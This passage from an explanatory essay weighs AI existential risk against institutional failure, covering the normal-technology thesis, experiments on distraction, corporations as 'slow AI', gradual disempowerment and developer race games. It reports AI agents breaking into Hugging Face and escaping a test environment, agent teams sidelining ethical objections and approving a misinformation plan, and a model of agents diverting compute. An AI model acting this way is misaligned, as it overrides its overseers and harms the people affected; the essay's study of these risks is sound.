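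A more serious difficulty is that the four stages describe how people adopt a tool, but a system can also affect people who never adopted it. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, which had not adopted them.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say they think people can keep AI under control without first solving alignment, the problem of making a system's aims match its makers' intentions. They add that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Their methods are mostly familiar from other engineering: audits, monitoring, fail-safes, circuit breakers and "least privilege", which means giving a system only the access its task requires. A growing share of human work would consist of such supervision. They regard superintelligence, as usually conceived, as incoherent, partly because they distinguish capability from power. They expect harms like those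 of earlier technologies in capitalist societies, including inequality.

The AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2027* has AI systems automating AI research within a few years, rejects nearly all of this. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that adoption will be slow, that the speed limits will hold, that superintelligence can be dismissed and that control is sufficient. Yet the two sides wrote a joint statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in November 2025. They agreed that AI will be a normal technology until somebody builds "strong AGI", meaning systems that learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as the best people. They also agreed that if strong AGI arrives and people deploy it within a decade, the normal-technology view will have failed. Few positions in this dispute have such a clear condition for abandoning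 them. At the time, the three *AI 2027* authors' median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035.

### Resilience or nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor's policy follows from their expectation that people will keep many chances to respond. They recommend resilience, which means preparing society to absorb and recover from harm, over nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful AI in few hands. The Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a reading group's summary, lists four kinds of measure:

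- protecting democratic institutions and civil society;
- building the technical and policy skills that any defence will need;
- steps that help however AI develops;
- steps that make sense only if AI stays under human control.

They argue that nonproliferation is infeasible, and that it fails all at once because it relies on a single chokepoint. It also concentrates power in whoever guards that chokepoint, which makes it a poor choice if the main worry is what people will do with AI. These objections would clearly apply to the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, since nearly everything in it depends on controlling chips. Scher and colleagues would reply that resilience only helps if people survive the first failure of a superintelligence, so the choice between the policies depends on whether that failure would be final.

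*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, accepts much of the policy but rejects the reasoning. It argues that defensive work should not slow down while adversaries press on, precisely because AI is strange.

Another weakness of resilience as a remedy for human failure is that it requires governments to get better at ordinary policymaking, and they have so far been reluctant to invest in it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), also for the Knight Institute. They attribute the reluctance to sclerosis in the American federal government and to officials finding it easier to justify measures against AI companies than changes to society at large. They warn that policymakers who neglect resilience now may be forced into extraordinary measures that are more onerous and less effective.

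### What Narayanan has conceded about self-improvement

In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor barely discussed AI that improves itself. They thought the obstacles to powerful AI, such as the need for real-world data, lay outside the systems and could not be removed by better technical design. In a footnote, they admitted that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if self-improvement succeeded.

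The exception has since become more prominent. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote to machine-learning researchers in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave self-improvement as the example. Narayanan took the possibility seriously but was not "losing sleep over it".

In September, Anthropic published a chart of how much of its work AI now does. Narayanan responded that people wrongly equate delegating tasks, automating tasks, automating a whole process, faster progress, recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion, when each can happen without the next. The chart still showed no work at its highest level of automation, and Narayanan expects people to keep the work that falls between tasks, which is hard to specify but essential. Many software teams already have AI write almost all their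 code, but they ship products only moderately faster.

Narayanan wants to preserve this human bottleneck because it gives people points at which to supervise. Although he is the best-known defender of normality, he thinks human control could break if AI builds its successor with nobody in between, and he calls this fully closed loop a better target for regulation than computing power. He opposes a ban on large training runs, but his position is fairly close to that of Amodei, who wants laws to limit the speed of self-improvement. They still differ about where self-improvement would lead, since Narayanan doubts that even full self-improvement would produce superintelligence.

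### Does talk of extinction divert attention?

Lennard calls talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". She notes that the warnings of September 2026 came as opposition to data centres was growing and schools were banning AI from classrooms. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (October 2026), the science writer Philip Ball blames the industry for the whole story of existential risk. He argues that companies have set the terms of the debate for years, helped by a culture ill-equipped to question technologists. Ball is persuasive on why interviewers defer to people who build AI. But he also mentions Bostrom's 2014 book and Stephen Hawking's prophecies, and neither man ran an AI company, so the industry can hardly have imposed the story alone.

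Lennard sensibly sets aside whether executives mean to distract people, which is hard to establish. It is easier to test whether the talk does distract them. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and the third 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as an existential threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines differed in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how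 likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in all, and the adjusted p-values correct for multiple testing.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
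| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

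The experiments gave little evidence that talk of extinction crowds out worry about immediate harm. Only one rating of immediate harm fell, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That drop just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. In the first experiment, reading about extinction made people slightly more worried about immediate harm as well. In the third, participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

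*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, another LessWrong post, takes this to mean that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That goes too far, because participants read a few headlines once and answered straight away, whereas the critics have in mind years of coverage. More importantly, a respondent can rate both dangers a nine, but a ministry that hires ten people to study extinction has ten fewer salaries for investigating biased software, and a legislature has only so many days to debate AI. Testing for diversion in these institutions would require tracking budgets, bills and officials' time before and after the warnings. Hoes was more cautious in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

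Other research suggests that warnings about extinction draw little public attention away from other concerns about AI anyway. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI and conclude that campaigns centred on existential risk have not produced sustained mobilisation, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. Lennard's own examples are consistent with this, because opposition to data centres and classroom AI grew during years of prominent warnings about extinction.

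None of this addresses Stoller's version of the argument, in which companies write the rules however worried the public is. The voluntary accord between President Trump and six AI companies fits that description fairly well, but that does not show that talk of extinction caused it. The people most afraid of extinction were asking for binding limits, and Trump had dismissed their fears.

### Four meanings of "more pressing"

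One danger can be more pressing than another because it will arrive sooner, it is more certain, people can do more about it, or it is larger. Whether superintelligent AI or human institutional failure ranks first depends on which of these criteria is used.

| Danger | How soon? | How certain? | How tractable? | How large? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known harms of present AI | Now | Already happening | Ordinary laws can reduce many of them | Smallest of the three so far |
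| Nuclear war | Could start any day | Unknown | Arms control has a record to build on | Up to billions of deaths, with survivors |
| Losing control to a superintelligence | Not until somebody builds one | Disputed | No agreed method | Everyone, if the argument for danger holds |

Present harms rank highest for timing and certainty and lowest for size, while the reverse is true of superintelligence. Lennard and MIRI could both accept every entry in the table and still disagree about which danger is more pressing.

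Multiplying a danger's size by its probability doesn't settle where to spend money, because the choice also depends on how much the money would reduce each danger. Suppose one harm is certain to kill a million people, and a disaster that would kill eight billion has a 1 percent chance of happening. The disaster is far worse on average, with 80 million expected deaths. But if the same budget could either halve the certain harm or cut the chance of disaster by a thousandth of its value, the first option would save 500,000 lives and the second an expected 80,000, so the money should go to the smaller danger. If the budget could instead cut the chance of disaster by a hundredth of its value, the second option would save an expected 800,000 lives and be the better choice. A tenfold change in one estimate therefore reverses the decision, and nobody knows figures like these for AI to within a factor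 of ten.

Narayanan and Kapoor rely mostly on tractability, or how much people can usefully do now. They write that someone at the start of the industrial revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial world, but not for electricity or computers. A reviewer for Jotwell, a website where legal scholars recommend new work, takes them to mean that anything people do now about superintelligence will turn out to be mistargeted. The reviewer adds that Narayanan and Kapoor object only to overly aggressive safety laws, not to laws on deepfakes, lost jobs or environmental damage.

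The AI Futures Project objects both to setting aside "speculative" risks and to waiting until a risk is immediate. The case against waiting is strong when preparation takes a long time. If a danger is ten years away and a treaty against it would take ten years to negotiate, the work has to start today. But starting early helps only if people already know enough to negotiate the right treaty, which Narayanan and Kapoor doubt.

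### Several dangers at once

Hendrycks replied to critics of the 2023 statement that societies can manage several risks together. Fabrizio Gilardi drew the same lesson from the experiments, saying that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'". The joint statement in Asterisk suggests how this could work in practice. Its authors disagree about whether superintelligence is coming at all, but they all want outside audits, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government and monitoring for any secret intelligence explosion. They also oppose giving today's AI autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons. A legislature could pass all of these measures without deciding whose forecast for 2035 is right.

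The two sides stop agreeing where one proposes a remedy that the other considers dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor want AI to spread so that defenders can use it, but a treaty that froze development would deny defenders better tools, so no government can fully pursue both policies.

The reply also assumes that governments can handle several dangers at once. Lennard finds little comfort in a statement that ranks AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, given the "pitiful international commitments" to preventing either.

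## The view that companies, states and markets are already superhuman agents

Lennard assumes that governments could prevent catastrophes if the people in charge tried harder. Other writers think the problem is more fundamental. In their view, companies, states and markets are already artificial agents, more capable than any individual and only loosely tied to what people want. They conclude that what people fear from superintelligence has been happening, more slowly, for two or three centuries.

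### Companies as slow AI

In *Dude you broke the Future*, a talk to a hackers' congress in December 2017, the science-fiction writer Charles Stross calls corporations "very old, very slow" AIs. He dates their invention to between 1553 and 1844, when Britain began letting anyone register a company for a fee. A company is a legal person with goals, and it can replace any of its human parts, including the chief executive. Whatever they make, all companies must bring in revenue or fail. Stross therefore compares them with the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips because it has no other goal.

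Stross's main example is the car industry. Cars need roads, fuel and favourable planning laws, so car makers, oil companies and road builders lobby for all three. Nobody in this system wants road deaths, but it causes about 1.25 million a year. He grants that real companies are less single-minded than the paperclip machine, since they also chase new markets and indulge whoever is running them.

Ted Chiang, another science-fiction writer, turned the comparison against the people warning about AI. *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017) starts from Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and ends up covering the planet with strawberry fields. Chiang thinks this fairly describes technology companies, which pursue growth and ignore the damage. He argues that Silicon Valley's capitalists cannot picture the end of capitalism, so they picture unchecked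 capitalism ending the world and call it superintelligence. In his view, companies and the imagined AI both lack insight, the ability to notice that they have pursued a goal too far.

In *The Handover* (2023), the political theorist David Runciman traces the idea back to Thomas Hobbes, who described the state as an artificial man in 1651. Runciman argues that people built states and corporations to be artificial persons of this kind, able to make decisions, own property and outlive all their members. A state can borrow money that people not yet born will repay, which no natural person could do.

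### Markets and bureaucracies as alien minds

Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, had made a similar argument in a blog post, *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010). The "singularity" is the supposed moment when self-improving machines change the world beyond prediction. Shalizi thinks it already happened in the industrial revolution and was over by the end of 1918. It produced markets and modern bureaucracies, which Shalizi sees as vast, inhuman systems for processing information. These systems have an implacable drive to expand. Shalizi chose the word "drive" because "purpose" would make them sound too human.

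In 2023 he and the political scientist Henry Farrell applied this to language models in *The Economist*, and Farrell (2023) published a longer version, *Shoggoths amongst us*. Shoggoths are shapeless slaves in H. P. Lovecraft's horror fiction that rebel against their makers, and AI researchers had taken to drawing language models as shoggoths behind smiling masks. Farrell replies that markets, bureaucracies and democracies are shoggoths too. Each condenses more knowledge than any one mind can hold. A battery maker needs to know what lithium costs but not how anyone mines it, because the price summarises what the miners know. Official categories and opinion polls summarise citizens' lives and beliefs, and language models summarise text. All these summaries lose detail, and people can suffer badly when the lost detail is about them.

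Farrell also writes that none of these systems is intelligent or can make choices of its own, a point on which Farrell and Stross disagree. Instrumental convergence applies to things that pursue goals, so a company with a board and a strategy would have a reason to resist being closed down, but a market with no goal would not. "Superhuman agent" is a reasonable description of a company or a state, but it is closer to a metaphor when applied to a market.

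The economist Brad DeLong restated the idea in September 2025, in *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies*. His list of "slow-AI" also includes ideologies and professions, and he credits the Manhattan Project more to institutional design than to individual genius. But he concedes that the new AI systems are fast, adaptive and potentially autonomous. The concession is large because people have often survived slow AI by having time to respond to it.

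### Three conclusions from one analogy

Farrell concludes that the danger is not new. He argues that machine learning will not rise up against people, just as markets and bureaucracies have not, so researchers should stop imagining a future singularity and study how machine learning will combine with these older systems.

Chiang and Stross conclude that people should worry first about controlling the institutions they already have. *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds the practical reason that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would probably also be the most valuable thing in existence. Its owners would fight to keep it running, and shutting it down might be harder than shutting down the New York Stock Exchange.

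Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, reaches the opposite conclusion to Farrell. In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, his 2018 reply to Chiang, he agrees that companies and superintelligences are alike, because both are "non-human optimizers" that can know what people value without acting on it. Everyone who works at Facebook knows that people enjoy offline friendships, but the company has no incentive to act on this. If a company made entirely of people can ignore human values, it is hard to see why a machine couldn't.

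Alexander objects to using the resemblance as evidence that fears about AI are absurd. He points out that fusion power plants would resemble stars, yet nobody concludes that stars are the real fusion plants and that engineers will never build any others. He also distrusts the claim that Silicon Valley is projecting its own faults onto machines, because anyone who looks for resemblances can find them. The same reasoning would imply that physicists believe in black holes because famous physicists suck up resources from the rest of the university. He adds that Bostrom and Yudkowsky raised the worry about AI before technology billionaires took it up.

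Alexander is clearly right on the logic. But several of his commenters noticed that Chiang's essay is mainly about capitalism, and nothing in Alexander's reply shows that capitalism is safe. One also found a direct argument about AI in the essay that Alexander had not answered. Chiang writes that superintelligence is so poorly defined that it could just as well be a benevolent genie or a mathematician absorbed in unintelligible theorems. Another commenter replied that a harmless theorem-prover in one laboratory would not stop a dangerous system in another.

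### Self-improvement without an explosion

Companies have long been improving themselves without causing an intelligence explosion. Sebastian Benthall, then at Berkeley's School of Information, made this point in a LessWrong post, *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*. Organisations hire analysts, buy computers and fund AI research to make better decisions, which is roughly what Good expected an ultraintelligent machine to do. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, had objected that no organisation beats even an average person at everything, and that its thinking happens in brains that have to fit inside skulls. Benthall answered that an oil company does not need to compose music, and that it also thinks with its data centres.

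Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, turned the point into mathematics, using a formula from Bostrom:

dI/dt = O / R

Here I is a system's intelligence, O is the effort going into improving it, and R is "recalcitrance", or how hard it is to improve. A system that works on itself puts in more effort as it gets smarter, so O rises with I. If R stays constant, I grows exponentially. Benthall adds that R may rise too, because a system makes the easy discoveries first. If R rises in proportion to I, I grows at a steady pace.

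Suppose that I starts at 1 and O equals I. If R is always 10, intelligence grows by about 10 percent a year and reaches 148 after fifty years. If R is always ten times I, growth begins at the same pace but never speeds up, and intelligence reaches only 6. If R is ten times the square root of I, it reaches about 12. The outcome depends almost entirely on how quickly improvement gets harder, which nobody has measured for intelligence in general.

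Benthall expects self-improvement to get much harder, at least for prediction. Once a system's calculations are perfect, it cannot improve them further. It also cannot run faster than its hardware allows or get better data by examining its own code. He therefore expects many systems to compete for computers and data, with no single one in control, though he says this is not decisive. The limits he describes could still be far above human ability, and a system with money could buy more hardware and data, as companies do. One commenter on the LessWrong post wrote that organisations suffer severe diminishing returns, and another replied, "Yet they rule the world anyway." Slow growth gives people longer to respond, but the system could still become powerful.

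### Would the same argument condemn companies?

Katja Grace, a researcher who thinks AI may well be an existential risk, tested the argument for that risk by rewriting it with corporations in place of AI, in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). In her version, corporations pursue goals, but nobody knows how to give them exactly the goals people want, and a slightly wrong goal, pursued hard enough, is supposed to be disastrous. Corporations are also far more capable than individuals, so they should be expected to gather power until people lose control of the future.

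Most people who accept the argument about AI do not believe that companies will end humanity. Grace concludes that the argument proves too much. Companies seek power and cause harm, but their goals overlap enough with human ones that many people are glad they exist, and other organised groups can mostly control them. She anticipates the reply that companies contain people who restrain them, or are not smart or coherent enough to take over. In that case, she says, anyone making the argument about AI has to mention those features and show that AI lacks them.

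### A company and an AI system compared

Consider a company with 100,000 employees and an AI system running as 100,000 copies of one model.

| Feature | Company | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of thought | Human speed | Machine speed, which rises with better hardware |
| Copying a skilled worker | Takes years of training, or a raid on a rival's staff | Takes as long as copying a file, if there are chips to run it |
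| Communication between members | Slow, and managers lose detail at each level | Fast, but agents still lose sight of the whole task |
| Peak ability on one hard problem | About that of its best employee | Not limited by the best person |
| Dependence on human consent | Needs it for nearly everything | Needs people for chips, power and permission, but not for each decision |
| Whistleblowers | Can go to a regulator or a newspaper | Can object only through the channels it has |
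| Lifespan | Under 20 years on the main American share index | Soon out of date, but the file can last indefinitely |

Peak ability matters because adding more people does not raise it. Grace observes that if the hardest mathematics problem any person can solve is at level nine, human society as a whole cannot solve anything harder. An AI that solved a level-ten problem would be only slightly better than the best mathematician, but it would have outdone all of humanity at that task.

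A company of 100,000 people has about five billion possible pairs of people who could talk to each other. It uses a hierarchy to avoid most of those conversations, so information gets lost on the way up. A commenter on Benthall's post argued that well-designed software has much less of this problem, because the work of coordinating it need grow only slightly faster than the number of machines. However, some tasks are harder to divide among machines.

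The lifespan figure comes from Stross, who says it was 60 years in the 1950s and blames the fall largely on takeovers. A company that disappears in a takeover may carry on under another name, so the figure understates how long companies last.

Many companies now use AI, so a real company may combine features from both columns. As it automates more of its work, it gains the speed of an AI system and needs less consent from its staff.

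### What has limited the harm

Employees are probably the most important check on a company, because they have lives outside it and can refuse, resign or speak out. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the employees are AI. They gave 12 tasks to teams of agents and to single agents running the same model, mainly Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. In each task, the more profitable answer tended to be the less ethical one. For ten of the tasks, the team was a consultancy whose managers, specialists and interns emailed each other and wrote a proposal for a client.

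The teams did better on business goals than single agents did, but worse on ethics. On a seven-point scale based on Anthropic's published principles for Claude, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on the consultancy tasks. They refused more often, but still led by 2.27 points when the researchers left refusals out. Human raters who did not know who had written each proposal also preferred the single agents' ethics.

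The emails show how this happened. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did not consider ethics. Agents with a wider view raised concerns, but the others ignored them and later left them off emails. In one of the two software tasks, a reviewing agent approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation, although the reviewer's own system was more balanced.

The gap depends on the model and the task. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, it almost vanished on the consultancy tasks and on one about treating hospital patients, but it stayed the same size on a task about recommending news. Two OpenAI models showed little consistent gap. The study also has no human teams for comparison, and its consultancy tasks came from cases that American regulators had brought against real companies, where human consciences had apparently not been enough either. The clearest difference is that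 an employee whom colleagues cut out can go to a regulator, while these agents could email only the other agents on their contact lists. Designers could give agents an outside contact and keep every message for inspectors to read, though few companies would accept such record-keeping for their human staff.

Rivals are another check, since no company has ever been stronger than all the others and every government combined. Benthall predicts many competing AI systems, which would preserve this check if they really competed. But copies of one model have the same training, so they might share the same faults or cooperate more readily than rival companies do.

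The slowness of companies has also given the law time to catch up, though often late. Stross notes that the European Union's rule on website cookies took effect in 2011, when tracking had already moved on to other methods, and that Europe's highest court did not rule until 2017 that Uber, founded eight years earlier, was a taxi service. Regulators also tend to hire from the industries they regulate. Although Stross compares companies with AI, he thinks these mechanisms would fail badly against true AI because it would change too fast for them.

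Companies also need money, and AI agents might too. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a corporate form for groups of AI agents, so that the law can hold each group to account. If nearly every goal requires resources, as the idea of instrumental convergence implies, the threat of losing them gives the agents in charge a reason to take precautions. This threat can control the agents only while courts can still take the resources away.

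Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, finds a similar limit in an economic model where agents can divert computing power from their work to tasks of their own. Prices discourage this because the computing power left in production becomes more valuable as agents divert more. But diversion also raises the risk of a loss that hits everybody, and that loss reduces the return to honest work more than it reduces the reward from diverting. Prices therefore discourage diversion less as the shared danger grows. With plausible numbers, the model predicts little diversion for now, though Pinter got those numbers by asking AI models.

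### An answer to Grace

One reply to Grace is that she should have considered governments instead of companies. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that governments are the most powerful human organisations, and that they have built nuclear arsenals and apparently come close to using them several times. Companies might have done the same if governments had let them. An argument that also implies that governments are dangerous is less obviously absurd, although no government has yet ruled everyone or lasted for ever.

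The better reply is to name the features that make AI different, as Grace asks. A large company with 100,000 employees employs about one in 80,000 people worldwide. Those employees share most of everyone else's interests and can refuse orders, and hiring more of them adds less and less ability. A company therefore has no clear way to become stronger than the rest of humanity. An AI system might have one if it could add copies and speed without such steeply diminishing returns and act without much human cooperation.

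That reply preserves the argument that AI is dangerous, but limits it to misaligned systems that are smarter than a person and can either do without people or reliably get people to do what the systems need. An AI that still depends on willing engineers, power companies and owners is in much the same position as a company, so the record of companies is fair evidence about how much harm it would do.

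## The view that AI danger and institutional failure are one process

AI may not always depend on people, because companies and governments have their own reasons to stop needing people. Some researchers think AI would do its worst damage this way, with people losing control through decisions made in their own ministries, companies and markets.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known version of this view. It uses "alignment" for institutions as well as machines, so an economy or state is aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want. The argument has six steps.

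1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because institutions cannot run without human work and thought. In the United States, pay for labour makes up about 60 percent of GDP and consumer spending about 70 percent, so the economy mostly consists of people making things for other people.
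3. AI that works better or more cheaply than people removes the influence they have without trying, and weakens the rest. A strike achieves little if the employer doesn't need the strikers.
4. Institutions already reward some things that harm people, and AI would pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Trouble in one institution spreads to others. Companies that profit from automation can spend the money on lobbying against limits to it.
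6. If all these institutions drift away from human interests together, people end up unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to feed themselves.

People could lose their influence without any AI system seizing power or disobeying its owner, because a company that insists on human approval for every decision will tend to lose to one that doesn't. *Gradual Disempowerment* therefore treats aligning individual systems as necessary but not enough. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) puts more of the blame on institutions, which treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and remove it. People would keep the vote and their official positions, but automated processes would make the real decisions.

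### A state that no longer needs its citizens

Governments have always needed people to work, pay taxes and fight. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this need pushed states to be more responsive. Kulveit and colleagues also cite South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments had to invest in education, and democracy followed about two generations later.

Suppose a government raises 80 of every 100 units of revenue from workers and 20 from company profits. It spends 10 on schools, which make workers productive enough to pay an extra 15 in tax. Even a government that didn't care about children would fund those schools. Then AI takes over most of the work, and workers supply only 10 of every 100 units. If the extra tax shrinks in proportion, the schools bring in about 2 in extra tax and still cost 10. These figures are invented, but the same calculation applies to public health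 and anything else that pays for itself by making workers more productive.

The government may well keep the schools open because voters want them. But votes are now the schools' main protection, and the government has less to fear from ignoring voters. Rulers who ignored the public used to need police and soldiers to keep order, and these came from the same population and could refuse to shoot. Automated surveillance and weapons that worked as their owners intended would let rulers keep order without that risk. The citizens have lost most of their means of making the government listen, even though nobody has attacked them.

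Kulveit and colleagues warn that one obvious remedy, taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income, would move the problem from the economy to the state, because people would depend for their living on a government that no longer needed them.

The best real-world evidence comes from rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue. These states need little tax from their citizens, can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and tend to be less accountable. Norway is an exception, because it was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. That suggests strong institutions can survive a windfall, though Norway still taxes wages and, like every other state so far, needs its people to run the country.

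### Decisive and accumulative risk

In that example, people lose influence in a country that may be peaceful and rich. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) instead describes a slow route to collapse, which it calls accumulative risk. Smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. The paper contrasts this with decisive risk, the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects.

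Kasirzadeh's scenario is set in 2040. Convincing fakes have made public debate nearly impossible, household devices are open to hackers, governments watch everyone, and automation has removed nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Society could survive any one of these problems, but then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, governments are too busy at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

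Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed. This interconnection explains why a collapse would spread everywhere, but not why the survivors could never rebuild. Without a reason to rule out recovery, the scenario is a global catastrophe rather than an existential one.

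Kasirzadeh is more convincing about how people divide up the subject. Hinton told CNN in 2023 that his concerns about existential risk were different from the ethical concerns of the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not consider "existentially serious". If harms accumulate, separate regulators for disinformation, surveillance and employment could each see a manageable problem and miss the combined effect. Kasirzadeh recommends central control of the most advanced AI, on the model of nuclear non-proliferation, and a network of specialised regulators who share what they find.

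### Risk from inside human governance

*Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (Sornette, Lera and Wu, 2026) distinguishes exogenous shocks, which hit a society from outside, from endogenous ones, which grow out of its own tensions, and places AGI mainly in the endogenous group. It argues that societies have always pursued contradictory aims, such as economic growth and a stable environment, and avoided serious consequences because decisions took time and most mistakes stayed local. AGI would speed up decisions and tie economies and governments more closely together, so the contradictions would cause crises faster than institutions could adapt.

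Their evidence includes the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading algorithms reacting to one another within milliseconds caused wild swings in American share prices. They recommend deliberately keeping some friction, such as compulsory delays and several stages of approval for any AI decision that is very large or irreversible. Nuclear command systems already work like this.

They are less persuasive on goals. They cite Arrow's impossibility theorem, which proves that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. From this they conclude that humanity has no coherent interests for an AI to serve, and that an AGI that exposed humanity's contradictions would not be misaligned with it. But they also accept that people share the aim of humanity's survival. An AI that killed everyone would therefore be misaligned, even if people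 disagree about other goals.

### Why developers who fear the outcome may continue

Fortune (2026) reported that when Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he urged other researchers not to put their heads down just because "it's happening anyway". That phrase sums up a collective-action problem, in which each party acts sensibly on its own but all end up worse off.

Suppose that two developers, A and B, can each race or slow down. If both slow down, each gains 5, and if both race, each gains 3. If only one races, it gains 8 and the other gains 1. Racing also risks a catastrophe that would hurt them both. If the danger is small, each developer's expected loss is 2 when one races and 3 when both do. If the danger is large, the expected losses are 4 and 5. The table shows each developer's gain minus its expected loss, with A's result first. All the numbers are invented.

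| A's choice | B's choice | Small danger | Large danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Slow down | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| Race | Slow down | 6, −1 | 4, −3 |
| Slow down | Race | −1, 6 | −3, 4 |
| Race | Race | 0, 0 | −2, −2 |

When the danger is small, A does better by racing whatever B does. It gets 6 instead of 5 if B slows down, and 0 instead of −1 if B races. B is in the same position, so both race and get 0, when each could have had 5 if both had slowed down. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises even though both developers have taken the catastrophe into account.

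When the danger is large, A does better to slow down if B slows down and to race if B races, which is called a trust dilemma. With these numbers, A should slow down only if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. It is harder to be confident of this with more rivals. If there are five and each has an independent 80 percent chance of slowing down, the chance that all five do is about 33 percent.

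Researchers disagree about which game describes the real race. Abraham, Kavner and Moon model it as a prisoner's dilemma in a RAND report, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race between states to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, because it would make war and loss of control more likely for everyone. They conclude that cooperation is achievable. Root (2026), in another RAND publication, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that adding shared existential risks to the model could create conditions for cooperation.

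If AI competition is a prisoner's dilemma, each side would cheat even if it knew that the other was complying, so an agreement needs penalties. If it is a trust dilemma, an agreement mainly needs a way for each side to check on the other. Either kind would be hard to reach with developers who don't believe in the danger. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. They also warn that talk of a race could start one, because China might feel that it had to race if it came to believe that the United States was racing.

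### AI companies as fallible organisations

In July 2026, AI workers petitioned the American government for a way out of this problem. In their letter, "Pacing the Frontier", they asked the government to help build the tools needed to slow AI down if that became necessary, according to Fortune. The letter came a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They saw a real risk that development would accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed, the company's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival laboratories' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

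The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* explains that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under, but did not call it fake. His complaint was narrower than the headlines implied. He left two months before his shares would have vested, he told Axios, so he had no financial reason to exaggerate the importance of Anthropic's technology. Hubinger, who stayed, agreed that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

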